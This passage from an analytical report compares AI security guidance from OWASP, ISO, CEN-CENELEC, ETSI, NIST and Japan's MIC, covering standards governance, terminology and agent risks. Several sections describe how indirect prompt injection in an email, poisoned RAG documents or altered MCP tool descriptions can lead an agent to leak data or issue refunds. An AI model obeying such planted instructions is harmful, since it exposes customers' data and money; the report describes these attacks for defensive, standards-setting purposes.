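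Membership figures are a poor guide to how many people write the guidance. The 30,000 members that the GenAI Security Project announced in September are members of its LinkedIn community. OWASP says hundreds of experts contributed to the 2026 list.

### Who pays, and who checks

The GenAI Security Project takes money from companies that sell security products. Its September announcement named F5 and WitnessAI as new gold sponsors and Evoke Security and Mondoo as new silver sponsors. It also included praise for the new list from several security companies. Michael Bargury, co-founder of the AI agent security company Zenity, said the rise of excessive agency "tells enterprises where to start". Wilson is also an executive at the security company Exabeam.

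OWASP answered this concern when it announced the sponsorship programme in 2024, saying that sponsors' support helps it to provide "open and neutral resources". There is no sign that a sponsor has bought a place in the ranking, and the incident data now gives some protection, since a quarter of the weight comes from records that sponsors do not control. For excessive agency, those records supported the vote. A more general bias is more likely, because people who sell or run security tools are well represented among voters and may give less attention to risks that no product addresses. This could explain why misinformation received less attention, though a simpler explanation is that security staff don't regard wrong answers as their job.

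The AI Exchange has stricter rules on promotion than the GenAI Security Project, which publishes a directory of AI security products. The AI Exchange tells contributors not to promote commercial tools and to concentrate on open-source ones. However, it seeks sponsors, and one benefit it offers them is taking part in developing "global AI security guidelines, standards, and regulations". Anyone can do that for free through GitHub, so OWASP should say whether the offer is mostly marketing or gives sponsors access that others lack.

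Review is uneven across the projects. An expert board evaluated the Top 10 for agents before its release. The announcement of the 2026 LLM list describes a large group of contributors and the new incident data, but does not mention a similar board. There is also little outside scrutiny. SC Media produced its report on the list in partnership with the OWASP project, and the most detailed accounts of the method come from companies that sell security software. NIST and MIC, by contrast, received comments from organisations with no stake in the success of their documents.

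### Too many lists

OWASP's publications now overlap. Someone securing the shop's email agent could reasonably consult the Top 10 for LLM Applications, the Top 10 for agents, a list on data security for generative AI, a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities and the AI Exchange. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP added a framework in June 2026 for judging how mature an organisation's agent security is. In September it accepted a donated standard for controlling agents as they run.

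The GenAI Security Project replies that its lists apply to different cases. The LLM list is for a model that is one component of an application, and the agent list is for a model that acts by itself, with tools and a memory. The project concedes that neither list is complete without the other. The email agent, like many new systems, fits both descriptions, so its developer has to read both lists, even though the distinction is sensible in principle.

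An appendix to OWASP's 2026 LLM list links its ten risks to nine other frameworks and taxonomies, including MITRE ATLAS and the Cloud Security Alliance's matrix. Three of the nine come from OWASP's own GenAI Security Project. The nine do not include the AI Exchange, although its volunteers have added links from the Exchange to the Top 10. A developer who starts with the Top 10 and wants the longer explanation therefore has to find the right page of the Exchange without help.

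## How community guidance enters ISO and European standards

OWASP claims on the AI Exchange's front page that the guide "shaped" two formal standards: ISO/IEC 27090, on security threats to AI systems, and the draft security standard for the EU AI Act. If so, text that volunteers wrote on GitHub now has the backing of national standards bodies. Outsiders can't easily check the claim, because the committees discuss their drafts in private. Most of the evidence comes from Rob van der Veer, who leads the AI Exchange and works on both standards.

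### Citations, experts and liaisons

A community's work can enter a standard as a citation, as OWASP's AI Exchange did in ETSI's EN 304 223. OWASP doesn't have to do anything to be cited, but a citation gives it no say in what the standard requires.

Individual experts have more influence because national standards bodies appoint them to the working groups that write standards, where they can read drafts and propose text. Van der Veer joined the European group for the Netherlands, so he could bring OWASP's material to meetings but could not formally speak for OWASP.

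A liaison gives the organisation its own place in the group.

| | Citation | National expert | Liaison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Nobody | A person appointed by a national standards body | The organisation, through people it chooses |
| Sees drafts | No | Yes | Yes |
| Proposes text | No | Yes | Yes |
| Votes on the standard | No | No, but can advise the national body, which votes | No |

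OWASP has used all three, and other outside groups also choose between them. At a November 2025 meeting of the European committee on AI, trade unions and consumer groups attended in their own names, while people from the non-profit SaferAI attended as members of national delegations, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

### How a liaison works

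That committee is JTC 21, the CEN and CENELEC counterpart of JTC 1. Its Working Group 5 writes the security standard for the AI Act. OWASP became a liaison in 2024, and the steps, as van der Veer (2024), in *CEN/CENELEC Liaison summary*, described them to OWASP's board, were:

1. The organisation submits a request. OWASP did so in January.
2. The national members vote on it. OWASP's request passed after six weeks.
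3. The organisation signs an agreement. OWASP had signed by late May, though in July it was still waiting for confirmation that the signature had arrived.
4. The organisation chooses which working groups to join and pays about $700 a year for each.
5. It can then read the group's documents, submit text and attend meetings.

The working group may accept, change or reject the text it receives. Suppose OWASP wants a draft to warn that a filter can miss a password split across two pieces of a chatbot's answer. It sends a comment that names the clause, explains the problem and proposes new wording. The group then meets to resolve the comments. Some decisions come up again. ETUC reports that in late 2025 another JTC 21 group was going through more than 400 "reconsideration requests" on its risk management draft.

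If the group still rejects the warning, OWASP cannot vote against the standard. It would have to persuade a national standards body to take up the point.

### ISO/IEC 27090, from 2022 to 2026

ISO/IEC 27090 belongs to SC 27, JTC 1's subcommittee on information security. One of SC 27's working groups began the standard in 2022, according to *ISO/IEC 27090*, a guide by the consultancy IsecT.

ISO standards go through three main drafts. Experts first try to agree on a committee draft. For ISO/IEC 27090, comments on that draft closed on 21 March 2024 (Genorma, *ISO/IEC CD 27090*). National bodies then comment and vote on a draft international standard, and this stage ended on 10 July 2025, according to a listing by ISS, Serbia's standards body (*ISO/IEC DIS 27090*). ISO registered the final draft, which goes to a confirmation vote, on 12 March 2026 (ISS, *ISO/IEC FDIS 27090*). The standard came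 out on 14 October 2026 (ISS, *ISO/IEC 27090:2026*, 2026).

Each of the two votes needs approval from at least 75% of the member bodies that take part (ISO, 2026). ANSI, BSI and JISC can vote, but NIST, the UK government and OWASP cannot.

The standard gives guidance rather than requirements. Its main clauses cover applying ordinary information security to AI, the ways attackers can compromise an AI system, and the defences, including how they affect one another. Annexes match attacks to the stages of a system's life and the assets at risk, describe AI versions of conventional attacks, and cover federated learning (training a shared model on data that stays with its owners).

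IsecT counts at least a dozen threats, including:

- data and model poisoning
- evasion, in which an attacker crafts inputs to mislead a model
- membership inference and model inversion, which reveal what was in the training data
- model theft
- prompt injection
- output injection, in which a model's output carries an attack on other software

The standard describes each threat in about a page, including what it could do and how to detect and reduce it. This makes the standard closer to an introduction than to the much longer AI Exchange. Readers who want more detail can follow the references. IsecT's *AI security standard at FDIS* (2026) counted more than 100 of them in the final draft.

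IsecT's main criticism is that the standard concentrates on deliberate attacks and largely omits accidents, design flaws and insiders. The committee seems to have chosen part of this focus, since the scope changed from "security threats and failures" in the 2024 committee draft to threats and compromises "specific to" AI systems in the 2025 draft. Many other standards cover bugs and power cuts, but leaving out insiders is harder to defend, since an employee with access to training data is well placed to poison it.

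### The security standard for the EU AI Act

The European Commission requested the European draft, prEN 18282, to support Article 15(5) of the AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to resist attacks. The project began on 2 October 2024, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a page by Germany's standards body, DIN.

In February 2025, van der Veer told OWASP's board that the working group had approved a draft, which had gone to the Commission and EU countries for consultation (*OWASP's role in standardization*, 2025). But by December the group was rewriting the whole draft. ETUC reports that the Commission's review had found that it needed several improvements before it could serve as a harmonised standard. Commission officials blamed the delays to the AI Act standards largely on a shortage of technical expertise, which is a good argument for letting OWASP help.

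The new version went to public enquiry on 7 May 2026. iTeh's *prEN 18282* (2026) gives the original due date as 27 August 2025, more than eight months earlier. CEN and CENELEC's national members, including BSI, could comment. DIN kept the German enquiry open until 15 July (DIN, 2026), and the Nordic standards bodies held a webinar in June on how to take part, according to SFS's *Public Enquiry Seminar* (2026).

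The working group still has to resolve the comments and put a final text to the vote. The listings by iTeh and DIN give no publication date. ISO/IEC 27090 was published 15 months after its enquiry ended, and the same interval would mean publication of the European standard in about October 2027. It could be published sooner, because JTC 21 has set strict time limits for resolving comments. The Commission also has to accept the standard before it creates any legal presumption.

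CEN-CENELEC's enquiry draft, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), is much more formal than ISO/IEC 27090. A provider has to identify its system's vulnerabilities and threats, decide which risks matter, choose measures, test them and document the results. The measures address data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. The draft has separate subclauses on how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each problem. Providers can use other measures if a technique is not reasonably attainable, but they have to justify them in the technical documentation.

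Generative AI does not fit well into this scheme. The draft defines direct and indirect prompt injection, but it covers threats related to generative models in a single clause of about a page, without the five-part treatment. The scheme follows the wording of Article 15(5), which EU lawmakers did not write mainly with chatbots in mind. Prompt injection comes first in OWASP's own Top 10, so the law shaped this part of the draft more than OWASP did.

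### What the AI Exchange contributed

Van der Veer and OWASP have made several claims about their contribution. The earliest is in van der Veer's February 2024 slides, *(Gen)AI security & privacy controls*. He repeated it that December in a talk for OWASP, *AI and OWASP*, and added a page count for the ISO standard. An earlier edition of OWASP's guide and OWASP's current *AI Security Overview* give page counts for both standards.

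| Source of the claim | ISO/IEC 27090 | AI Act standard |
|---|---|---|
| Slides, February 2024 | No figure | Text "adopted verbatim" |
| Slides, December 2024 | 78 pages contributed | Text "adopted verbatim" |
| Earlier edition of the AI Exchange | 70 pages contributed | 50 pages contributed |
| Current AI Exchange | 70 pages contributed | 70 pages contributed |
| Length of the whole draft | 46 pages (2025) | 57 pages (2026) |

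The last row comes from the German sellers' listings, DIN Media's *Cybersecurity* (2025) and DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Page counts depend on layout, but both contributions were longer than the drafts they were meant for, so the committees must have cut, condensed or rejected much of the material. OWASP doesn't say how much the committees kept, or why its figure for the ISO standard fell from 78 to 70.

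"Adopted verbatim" is a stronger claim, but it is about an early text. Van der Veer first made it about eight months before the prEN 18282 project formally started and almost two years before the rewrite. Some of the wording may have survived, but the claim is not evidence that it did.

Some evidence besides OWASP's own account suggests that the AI Exchange contributed to ISO/IEC 27090. Researchers have known about most of the threats in the standard for years, so their presence in the AI Exchange is weak evidence. Output injection is a less established category, and van der Veer's February 2024 slides also list it, as "Model output contains injection attack". The slides also have a table that sorts threats by life cycle stage and by the asset they affect, much like the first annex of the published standard. He presented the table a month before comments closed on the committee draft.

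These similarities make it likely that the AI Exchange and the standard influenced each other, but they do not show which came first. Van der Veer was already in the ISO working group and may have brought ideas back from it. A missing citation would not settle this either, because the AI Exchange's licence lets a committee use its text without credit. All the direct evidence of what OWASP contributed comes from OWASP and van der Veer, and neither has published a list of what the committees accepted. "Contributed substantially to" would be a fair description of OWASP's role, but OWASP has not demonstrated that "shaped" is accurate, though it may be.

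OWASP also does not report what its reviewers proposed for prEN 18282 in summer 2026, or what happened to their comments. It lists 17 reviewers, including employees of OpenAI, UBS, Capgemini and the defence company L3Harris. Eleven of the 17 are listed in the United States or Nigeria. The public enquiry is for people in CEN-CENELEC's member countries, so OWASP's liaison may have been the only practical way for those eleven to comment. The liaison also allows an OpenAI employee in the United States to help review a standard for a European law as an OWASP volunteer, whether or not OpenAI itself takes part.

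### Who speaks for OWASP

Van der Veer told the board that OWASP needed liaison status because its involvement in both standards had until then "depended completely" on him. Some people in the European committees also questioned OWASP's status, because it was not an official standards organisation. As a liaison, OWASP could send other volunteers with him or in his place, and its text would no longer look like the work of "Rob and his team".

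The board's treasurer, Bil Corry, asked how OWASP should organise its side. He suggested a standards committee, a mailing list or a call for volunteers, and asked who would direct them. In early July the board decided to set up a project to coordinate its links with standards organisations. Van der Veer asked to be left out. He wanted to spend his limited time on the two standards and on the AI Exchange and other OWASP projects, and thought project teams should deal directly with the committees' chairs. He recruited two candidates for the coordinating work.

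That did little to reduce OWASP's dependence on him. In December 2024, his slides listed him as both co-editor in Working Group 5 and OWASP's liaison officer to CEN-CENELEC. In the AI Exchange's current roadmap, he leads or co-leads the work on aligning standards, mapping the guide to other frameworks and bringing research for the AI Act back into the guide. The summer review suggests this dependence may be easing, since OWASP credits Violeta Klein, a contributor in Bulgaria, with leading it. OWASP now also has an *ISO Liaison Working Group*, which describes its purpose as bridging the gap between OWASP's practical guidance and ISO's standards.

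Sharing the workload leaves open who decides OWASP's position. In the 2024 thread, the board discussed organisation and publicity. In February 2025, van der Veer proposed a press campaign presenting OWASP as leading the way in "pragmatic" AI standards, and the members who replied supported it. Nobody in either thread asked what was in the contributed text or whether other OWASP experts agreed with it. In practice, OWASP's position was whatever the AI Exchange had written. OWASP could consult its experts, as national standards bodies consult theirs, by publishing its comments and inviting objections before submitting the comments, at least when a draft is open to the public.

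Van der Veer's roles could also conflict. A co-editor is supposed to serve the whole working group, while a liaison officer promotes one organisation's work. He may have to help the group decide on comments from OWASP. He has been open about holding both positions, and OWASP says the EU member states elected him co-editor. National bodies can still reject the text. There is no sign that he has abused either role, but appointing someone else as liaison officer would be an easy precaution.

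### Independent agreement or the same authors?

The AI Exchange, ISO/IEC 27090 and prEN 18282 describe many of the same attacks. A reader could take this overlap as three groups of experts reaching the same conclusion, and OWASP encourages that view by describing the AI Exchange as "the consensus on AI security and privacy".

That is partly right about the existence of the attacks. Researchers demonstrated poisoning, evasion and model inversion before any of these documents existed, so any competent group would have included them. The national bodies that voted for ISO/IEC 27090 had no obvious reason to favour OWASP.

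The AI Exchange's first framework came from van der Veer's employer, and he has worked on the AI Exchange's guide, ISO/IEC 27090 and the European draft standard for the AI Act. He was also lead author of ISO/IEC 5338, on the life cycle of AI systems, which ISO/IEC 27090 draws on. The European draft takes its definition of data poisoning, with small changes, from the 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 27090. The AI Exchange's volunteers are also adding their research for the European standard to the guide, so if the two agree more closely next year, that will not be independent support for either.

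The overlap extends beyond these three. Van der Veer's 2024 slides list him as an adviser to ENISA, which is one of the most-cited sources in NIST's draft Profile. John Sotiropoulos, who wrote the UK's implementation guide, used to be the AI Exchange's liaison to several institutes. SANS Institute's *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026) reports that seven organisations, including OWASP, NIST, the Cloud Security Alliance and CoSAI, formed a group called MOSAIC to coordinate their guidance, at a forum the AI Exchange convened in April 2026.

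Shared authors therefore better explain the agreement between the AI Exchange and the two standards. When all three recommend the same defence, that amounts to roughly one expert opinion, not three. This is not a reason to distrust the advice. Few people know both AI security and standards work, and if they had stayed in separate groups, companies would probably have faced three incompatible lists. But people who write in several places can repeat a mistake in all of them and find it hard to notice. The most useful check on the European draft came from the Commission, which had its own reasons for reading it and sent it back to the group for more work.

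### What the formal route costs

The delay is a bigger drawback than the fee. ISO/IEC 27090 took four years, and OWASP published all three editions of its Top 10 for LLM Applications in that time. IsecT's *AI security standard 27090* says ISO standards usually take three years or more and that this one began in the year ChatGPT appeared. The delay matters less for a description of data poisoning than for advice on agents, which hardly anyone was using when the work began.

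Drafts in JTC 21 are confidential until the public enquiry, so the AI Exchange's volunteers, who work in the open, cannot post one on GitHub and discuss it there. Volunteers outside the working group may not learn for a year or more whether the draft still includes their text.

Volunteers may have to pay to see the draft standards. DIN sells the draft of prEN 18282 from €149.80, and DIN's *ISO/IEC FDIS 27090* (2026) lists the final draft of the ISO standard from €233.60, about three times the price of the previous draft. The AI Exchange and ETSI's standards are free. Volunteers' text can go into a European standard, but CEN-CENELEC reserves all rights in its own text. If its editors improve a volunteer's paragraph, the volunteer cannot simply copy the better version back into the community's guide.

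## Where the documents differ in vocabulary and requirements

Experts who sit on several committees have brought many of the same attacks into each committee's guidance, but the documents still use different terms and differ on who should act. Indirect prompt injection is useful for comparing them because nearly all AI security guidance covers it. In the earlier example, a stranger's email tricked a shop's AI agent into revealing another customer's address. The documents differ on what the shop should have done beforehand.

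### One attack in six documents

| Document | Name for the attack | Who should act | What they should do | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's taxonomy and draft Cyber AI Profile | Indirect prompt injection | The organisation that runs the system | Give AI systems their own permissions and apply least privilege to agents | Voluntary; the Profile is still a draft |
| EN 304 223 | Indirect prompt injection, in the introduction only | Developers and System Operators | Design systems to withstand adversarial attacks; limit permissions on other systems | "Shall", for anyone who claims to conform |
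| MIC guidelines | Indirect prompt injection attack | Developers and providers | Train the model to rank instructions; check prompts, outside data and outputs; limit permissions | Examples to choose from |
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | A form of prompt injection (LLM01:2026) | Whoever builds the application | Assume the model will be fooled, limit its permissions and check its outputs | Advice |
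| MITRE ATLAS | A form of LLM prompt injection (AML.T0051) | Nobody in particular | Choose from the mitigations linked to the technique | None; it is a catalogue |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Prompt injection | Organisations in general | Detect the attack and reduce its effects | Guidance without requirements |

EN 304 223 is the only one of the six documents that contains requirements, but it is also the vaguest about prompt injection. This is a bigger problem than the differences in naming, which matter least because anyone who knows the term "prompt injection" can find the right page in most of the documents.

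An assessor therefore has to work out from general wording what the standard requires. ETSI defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model with specially crafted inputs, which fits the stranger's email. The requirement to withstand adversarial attacks should therefore apply. Other provisions that look relevant fit less well:

- Developers, Data Custodians and System Operators have to check and sanitise data and inputs "when designing the model", and again when they revise it. Read literally, this does not cover an email that arrives a month after launch.
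- Developers should make sure that outputs do not give System Operators or End-users "unintended influence over the system". The stranger is probably neither.
- Threat modelling should cover attacks specific to AI, and the examples are data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference.

The requirement to limit an AI system's permissions is more useful. If the shop's agent could open only the orders of the customer it was writing to, it couldn't leak another customer's address. NIST, MIC and OWASP also recommend limiting permissions, so a shop with time for only one measure should probably choose this one.

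The documents differ more on who is responsible. MIC declined to assign responsibility for threats, even when a company called Hirota Kaihatsu asked for limits on the responsibility of small firms whose whole product is a user interface on top of a model from Anthropic or Google. Such a firm can hardly screen what users type, because the same words can mean different things. "Try it" is a request for a cyberattack if the user has just asked about recent security holes, but not if they have just asked about popular games to play with AI. Fujitsu asked for a clear division of roles at each stage of a system's life and got much the same reply.

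Under EN 304 223, a firm like that would normally be a Developer, because it adapts a model into a new system. To conform, it would have to design the system to withstand adversarial attacks. A small Japanese firm that starts selling in Europe could therefore go from having no assigned responsibility to having one that Hirota Kaihatsu considers close to impossible to meet.

Documents that use the same term can still differ in what it covers. MIC's example of indirect prompt injection is a doctored file on the web that a model reads. Salesforce asked MIC to include instructions hidden in documents that a RAG system searches, such as PDFs, and PwC asked it to include files that users upload. MIC replied that its example could cover both. That reading is sensible, but it appears in the consultation replies rather than the guidelines, where a developer would look for it.

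The documents differ in three ways: they use mismatched names, have different ideas of what counts as security, and give conflicting instructions. The mismatched names are the easiest to find.

### Names that do not match

The Japan Association of New Economy and Rakuten noticed that MIC and J-AISI seemed to use different names for the same attack. J-AISI writes about "model poisoning", and MIC about attacks that introduce a tampered model. The association and Rakuten asked MIC to use a single term or, if MIC meant something different, to map one term to the other.

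MIC replied that the attacks are different in nature. In J-AISI's definition, the attacker alters a model's information or its training program, so that the model later malfunctions, wastes computing power or leaks training data. In MIC's definition, the attacker supplies a doctored language model from outside, and someone else builds it into their system. Because the first definition concerns what is done to the model and the second concerns how it reaches the victim, an attacker who alters a model and uploads it to a model-sharing site has done both. MIC was right that the definitions differ, but it left the guidelines unchanged, so readers still find two similar terms without an explanation.

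"Data poisoning," by contrast, is one name for several things. ETSI limits it to malicious data in training datasets. MIC also defined it as tampering with the data a model learns from. Fujitsu then described stuffing a malicious document with keywords so that a RAG system always ranks it near the top of its search results, and Salesforce asked for a warning about poisoned RAG data. MIC added in a footnote that data poisoning can include tampering with data that a RAG system looks up, although the model never learns from it.

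Planting such a document in the shop's help pages is data poisoning under MIC's footnote but not under ETSI's definition. Under MIC's footnote, it is also indirect prompt injection if the document contains instructions. OWASP might put it under vector and embedding weaknesses. A company that reports its data poisoning incidents to customers in Japan and Europe could accurately give them different totals.

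The definitions also differ on intent. ETSI's refers to "malicious data", while MIC's requires only that someone tampers with the data and makes the model produce improper outputs. The artists who add protective noise to their pictures therefore have a good argument that their work falls outside ETSI's definition, but a weaker one that it falls outside MIC's. One person told MIC that website owners have to hide prompt injections in their pages' code because some crawlers (programs that collect web pages automatically) ignore requests to stay away. MIC gave this person the same answer it gave the artists.

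Cisco asked MIC to separate prompt injection from jailbreaking, which usually means getting a model to break its own safety rules. MIC pointed to its existing footnote, which follows OWASP in treating jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. The distinction matters little for text that a user types, because the defences are much the same. It matters more for indirect prompt injection. A provider can suspend a jailbreaker's account because the jailbreaker is normally the user, but suspending the user's account after an indirect attack would often punish the victim.

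MIC was more willing to change a term when it didn't have to agree on a replacement. Its draft annex used "LLM as a Judge" for a second model that screens the first model's inputs and outputs. An individual objected that the phrase usually means using one model to grade another's answers. MIC deleted the term, even though Cisco and Fujitsu had used it in MIC's sense in their comments.

### When "AI" became "SI"

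The largest change in vocabulary came on 29 September 2026, when the White House replaced "AI" with "SI" in federal usage (Executive Order 14434). The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) that the order covers official correspondence, public communications, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory material. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants stay as they are unless an agency or Congress changes them.

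The order takes its definition of SI from the legal definition of AI in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. ETSI's definition of an AI system is similar but also mentions generating content, so US agencies and European standards bodies now have different names for almost the same thing. The order also gives "superintelligence" a second meaning, since outside the US government the word typically means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, as Giella (2026) points out in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

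*AI by any other name?* (Dickey, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's assistant for science and technology, had 60 days to propose legislation that would define SI in federal law and possibly change how existing laws refer to AI. The deadline was 28 November. There was no public sign of a proposal by 6 December, though Kratsios could have submitted one privately. If Congress eventually limited SI to more advanced systems, "SI" and "AI" would no longer be interchangeable, and readers would have to check whether guidance on "SI systems" still covered something as simple as a spam filter.

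NIST began the change quickly. It had retitled its main AI page by 30 September, and its projects followed.

| Earlier name | Current name |
|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence (topic page) | Super intelligence |
| Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) | Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS) |
| Cyber AI Profile | Cyber SI Profile |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) |

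NIST renamed the overlays project on 20 October but did not alter earlier publications, so the COSIS page offers an outline titled "Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems". The same page invites people to help with overlays for "AI systems" in one place and "SI systems" in another. Other names had already changed. CAISSI was the AI Safety Institute until 2025, and FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes how NIST also dropped "Safety" from the name of its consortium. Someone tracing the institute's work has to search under three names to find all of it.

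Readers abroad can still follow existing citations. EN 304 223 cites NIST's AI RMF and attack taxonomy by titles that have not changed. New material is harder to find, because a search for "AI agents" could miss a NIST page that mentions only "SI agents". Searching for "SI" instead could miss almost everything from before October. "SI" is also a poor search term because it usually stands for the International System of Units, on which NIST publishes the official US guides, and in Japan's technology industry it commonly means systems integration. A literal translation of "super intelligence" could give Japanese readers the impression that NIST is writing controls for machines that do not exist yet.

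NIST has helped a little by noting on its topic tag that many earlier publications use "artificial intelligence". Foreign bodies can also avoid confusion by citing document numbers, since the draft Profile is still IR 8596 whatever its project is called. Readers will still need to search for both terms, even for new US documents, because Giella found in December that some federal agencies were still writing "AI".

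The new term may cause more trouble in contracts than in searches. Wiley expects it to appear in federal solicitations and procurement documents. A British supplier could have an old contract that calls a chatbot AI and a new one that calls the same chatbot SI. The supplier would need to check that the definitions match before reusing its security paperwork. State laws, international standards and most companies' policies still refer to AI, so changing everything to "SI" would create a mismatch with those instead.

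### What counts as security

Documents can also use the same word but differ in how much it covers. Human error, false information, attackers who use AI and human oversight are all borderline topics in AI security, and each body sets the boundary differently.

| Subject | Who includes it | Who limits or excludes it |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents and human error | ETSI requires systems to withstand failures and unexpected inputs | MIC mentions human error in a footnote; ISO/IEC 27090 concentrates on deliberate attacks |
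| False information | OWASP ranks misinformation seventh | MIC excludes disinformation; DSIT kept safety out of the UK code |
| Attackers who use AI | NIST covers them under Thwart | MIC and ETSI concentrate on protecting AI systems |
| Human oversight | ETSI devotes a principle to it | MIC suggests asking users to approve some actions |

Whether a document covers accidents has practical consequences. Suppose an engineer at the shop gives the agent administrator rights by mistake, and the agent mistakenly deletes a customer's order. Even without an attack, the shop would have a problem under EN 304 223, which requires it to limit permissions and plan for failures. ISO/IEC 27090 contains much less guidance on such a case. Accidents and attacks are also hard to separate in practice, because the administrator rights that cause an accident could later make an attack much worse.

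Individuals asked MIC to treat mass-produced disinformation as a security threat. Two comments pointed out that MITRE ATLAS includes harm to society among the effects of attacks. MIC replied by repeating its definition of security. One comment added that MIC's own annex lists disinformation among the outputs a developer can train a model to avoid. MIC excludes disinformation as a threat but includes a defence against it, because training a model to refuse harmful requests also improves security.

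MIC received opposing requests about attackers who use AI. Palo Alto Networks wanted the government to promote AI as a defence, because attackers with AI now move too fast for people to respond by hand. The company quoted Japan's new cybersecurity strategy, which the Cabinet approved on the day the consultation opened and which mentions both attacks on AI and attacks that use AI. The Japan Association of New Economy asked MIC to discuss the two kinds of attack separately, and warned that measures against the misuse of AI could have harmful side effects.

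MIC limited its guide to protecting AI systems. This seems right for a technical guide, since a company needs protection from convincing phishing emails whether or not it has AI of its own. Palo Alto Networks also sells the kind of defence it recommended. But NIST's draft Profile gives each subject its own column, which shows that one document can cover both without confusing them.

MIC's guidance also covers attacks on AI more narrowly than some of the other documents do. Its annex covers membership inference and model inversion only for image recognition. PwC asked MIC to add them for language models, and MIC replied that the main threats to the two kinds of system can differ. ETSI recommends including both attacks in threat modelling for AI systems in general, so a Japanese provider that relied on MIC's list might not have considered them when a European customer asked.

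ETSI's provisions on human oversight contain both a recommendation and a requirement. Developers or System Operators *should* build in the means for people to oversee a system. If they use oversight to control a risk, however, they *shall* design, verify and maintain technical measures that make it work. The shop can conform without having an employee approve each refund. But if it cites employee approval as its defence against fraud, it needs a working approval step, not just a written policy.

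In Japan, the consumer group NACS asked MIC to recommend confirmation dialogs more strongly, especially before a system sends information outside. It wanted them to become the rule for payments and contracts if AI systems become more autonomous. An individual warned that people who have to approve everything stop checking what they approve. MIC revised its annex to suggest asking for approval based on how much an action would affect the user. This is a reasonable answer to both comments, since a shop could ask for approval before a payment but not before each search of its order records.

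### Instructions that conflict

Of the six documents compared here, only EN 304 223 has requirements, so an organisation that follows it can ignore any conflicting advice in the others. There seems to be no documented case of two instructions in these documents that an organisation could not follow together. Cisco warned MIC about the cost of a purely Japanese standard but did not give an example of such a conflict.

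Logging comes closest to creating a conflict between requirements. ETSI requires System Operators to log system and user actions so that they can investigate incidents and fix vulnerabilities. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires organisations to limit personal data to what they need for a stated purpose, and a customer's messages to a chatbot can contain a lot of personal data.

An operator can comply with both. ETSI does not require full copies of prompts or set a minimum time for keeping logs, and it notes that everyone involved may have data protection obligations. The shop could record which account contacted the agent, which orders the agent opened and where it sent its reply, and delete the message text after a short period.

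The best evidence of indirect prompt injection is in the text the agent read. If the shop has already deleted the stranger's email, its logs will show that the agent sent an address to the wrong person, but not why. If it keeps every email for a year in case of an attack, it may struggle to justify this to a data protection regulator. Restricting access to the full text and setting a fixed deletion date would help, but neither ETSI nor the GDPR specifies a date, so someone still has to choose one.

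The same disagreement came up in MIC's consultation. The Japan Association of New Economy feared that keeping complete logs would expose employees' unpublished ideas and make employees feel watched. Salesforce pointed out that logs can contain confidential information, which makes the logs themselves a security risk. NACS wanted providers to keep logs as evidence for consumers who complain, with rules on how long to keep them and who may read them. MIC referred the two business commenters to a footnote stating that whether a provider can keep logs, and who can see them, depends on the system. A provider that chose not to log user actions could therefore still be within MIC's guidelines but could not conform to EN 304 223.

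Some tensions arise within a single document. ETSI requires System Operators to deliver security updates and to tell End-users before updating a model. If attackers are already exploiting a weakness, a long notice period would give them more time, but the standard does not set a period, so an operator can send the notice just before installing the update. ETSI also requires organisations to delete "applicable data" securely when they retire a system, but calls for an audit trail of the system's life. The word "applicable" can be read as allowing them to keep the records that an investigator might need.

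MIC removed one possible conflict before it published its guidelines. The draft's examples of improper outputs included a system prompt, or the contents of a RAG data store, that "should not be disclosed". An individual objected that copyright holders might need to inspect that data to find out whether a company had used their work, and that the company could cite the guidelines to refuse. MIC changed "disclosed" to "output". Under the final wording, a chatbot should not reveal the material to users, but the company is not discouraged from giving it to a court.

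## How each body handles AI agents

Companies were using AI agents before most governments had detailed security advice on them, so agents are a good test of how quickly each body can respond. OWASP published a list of agent risks in December 2025. NIST had proposed agent controls before then, but still had not drafted them a year after the list came out. MIC left agents out of its guidelines because it considered the subject too unsettled, and several companies objected.

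### What agents add

An agent plans a series of steps, uses tools to carry them out, and remembers what it has done. JIPDEC (2026), a Japanese foundation for the digital economy, takes this description from an academic survey of agents built on language models. Each of these abilities can make an attack more harmful.

Suppose the shop's agent reads an email with a hidden instruction to refund an order. A chatbot that only drafts replies would write an odd draft, and an employee would probably notice. An agent with access to the payment system could send the money before anyone looked. If it also saved a note that this customer was owed a refund, it might pay again next week, even after someone had deleted the email. Because the agent chooses its own steps, the shop can't list in advance everything it might do.

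Trainees on an IPA cybersecurity course wrote IPA's *生成 AI および AI エージェントを安全に活用するための手引書* (2026), a July handbook on using generative AI and agents safely. They note that the views are their own, not IPA's. The handbook warns that when one agent hands a task to another, the second may receive all of the first agent's permissions. For example, a shop's main agent that can issue refunds might ask a second agent to summarise a complaint. If the second agent also receives permission to issue refunds, text hidden in the complaint could trigger one, although summarising requires no access to money. The trainees recommend passing on only the permissions that the task needs.

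Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from Anthropic for connecting AI applications to files, databases and other software. An agent uses each tool's description to decide when to call it, so an attacker who alters the description can mislead the agent without sending it a message.

JIPDEC points out that under current Japanese law an AI agent is not a legal person, so when one causes harm, liability falls on the developer, provider or user. That makes it important to agree beforehand who sets the agent's permissions.

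### Why MIC left agents out

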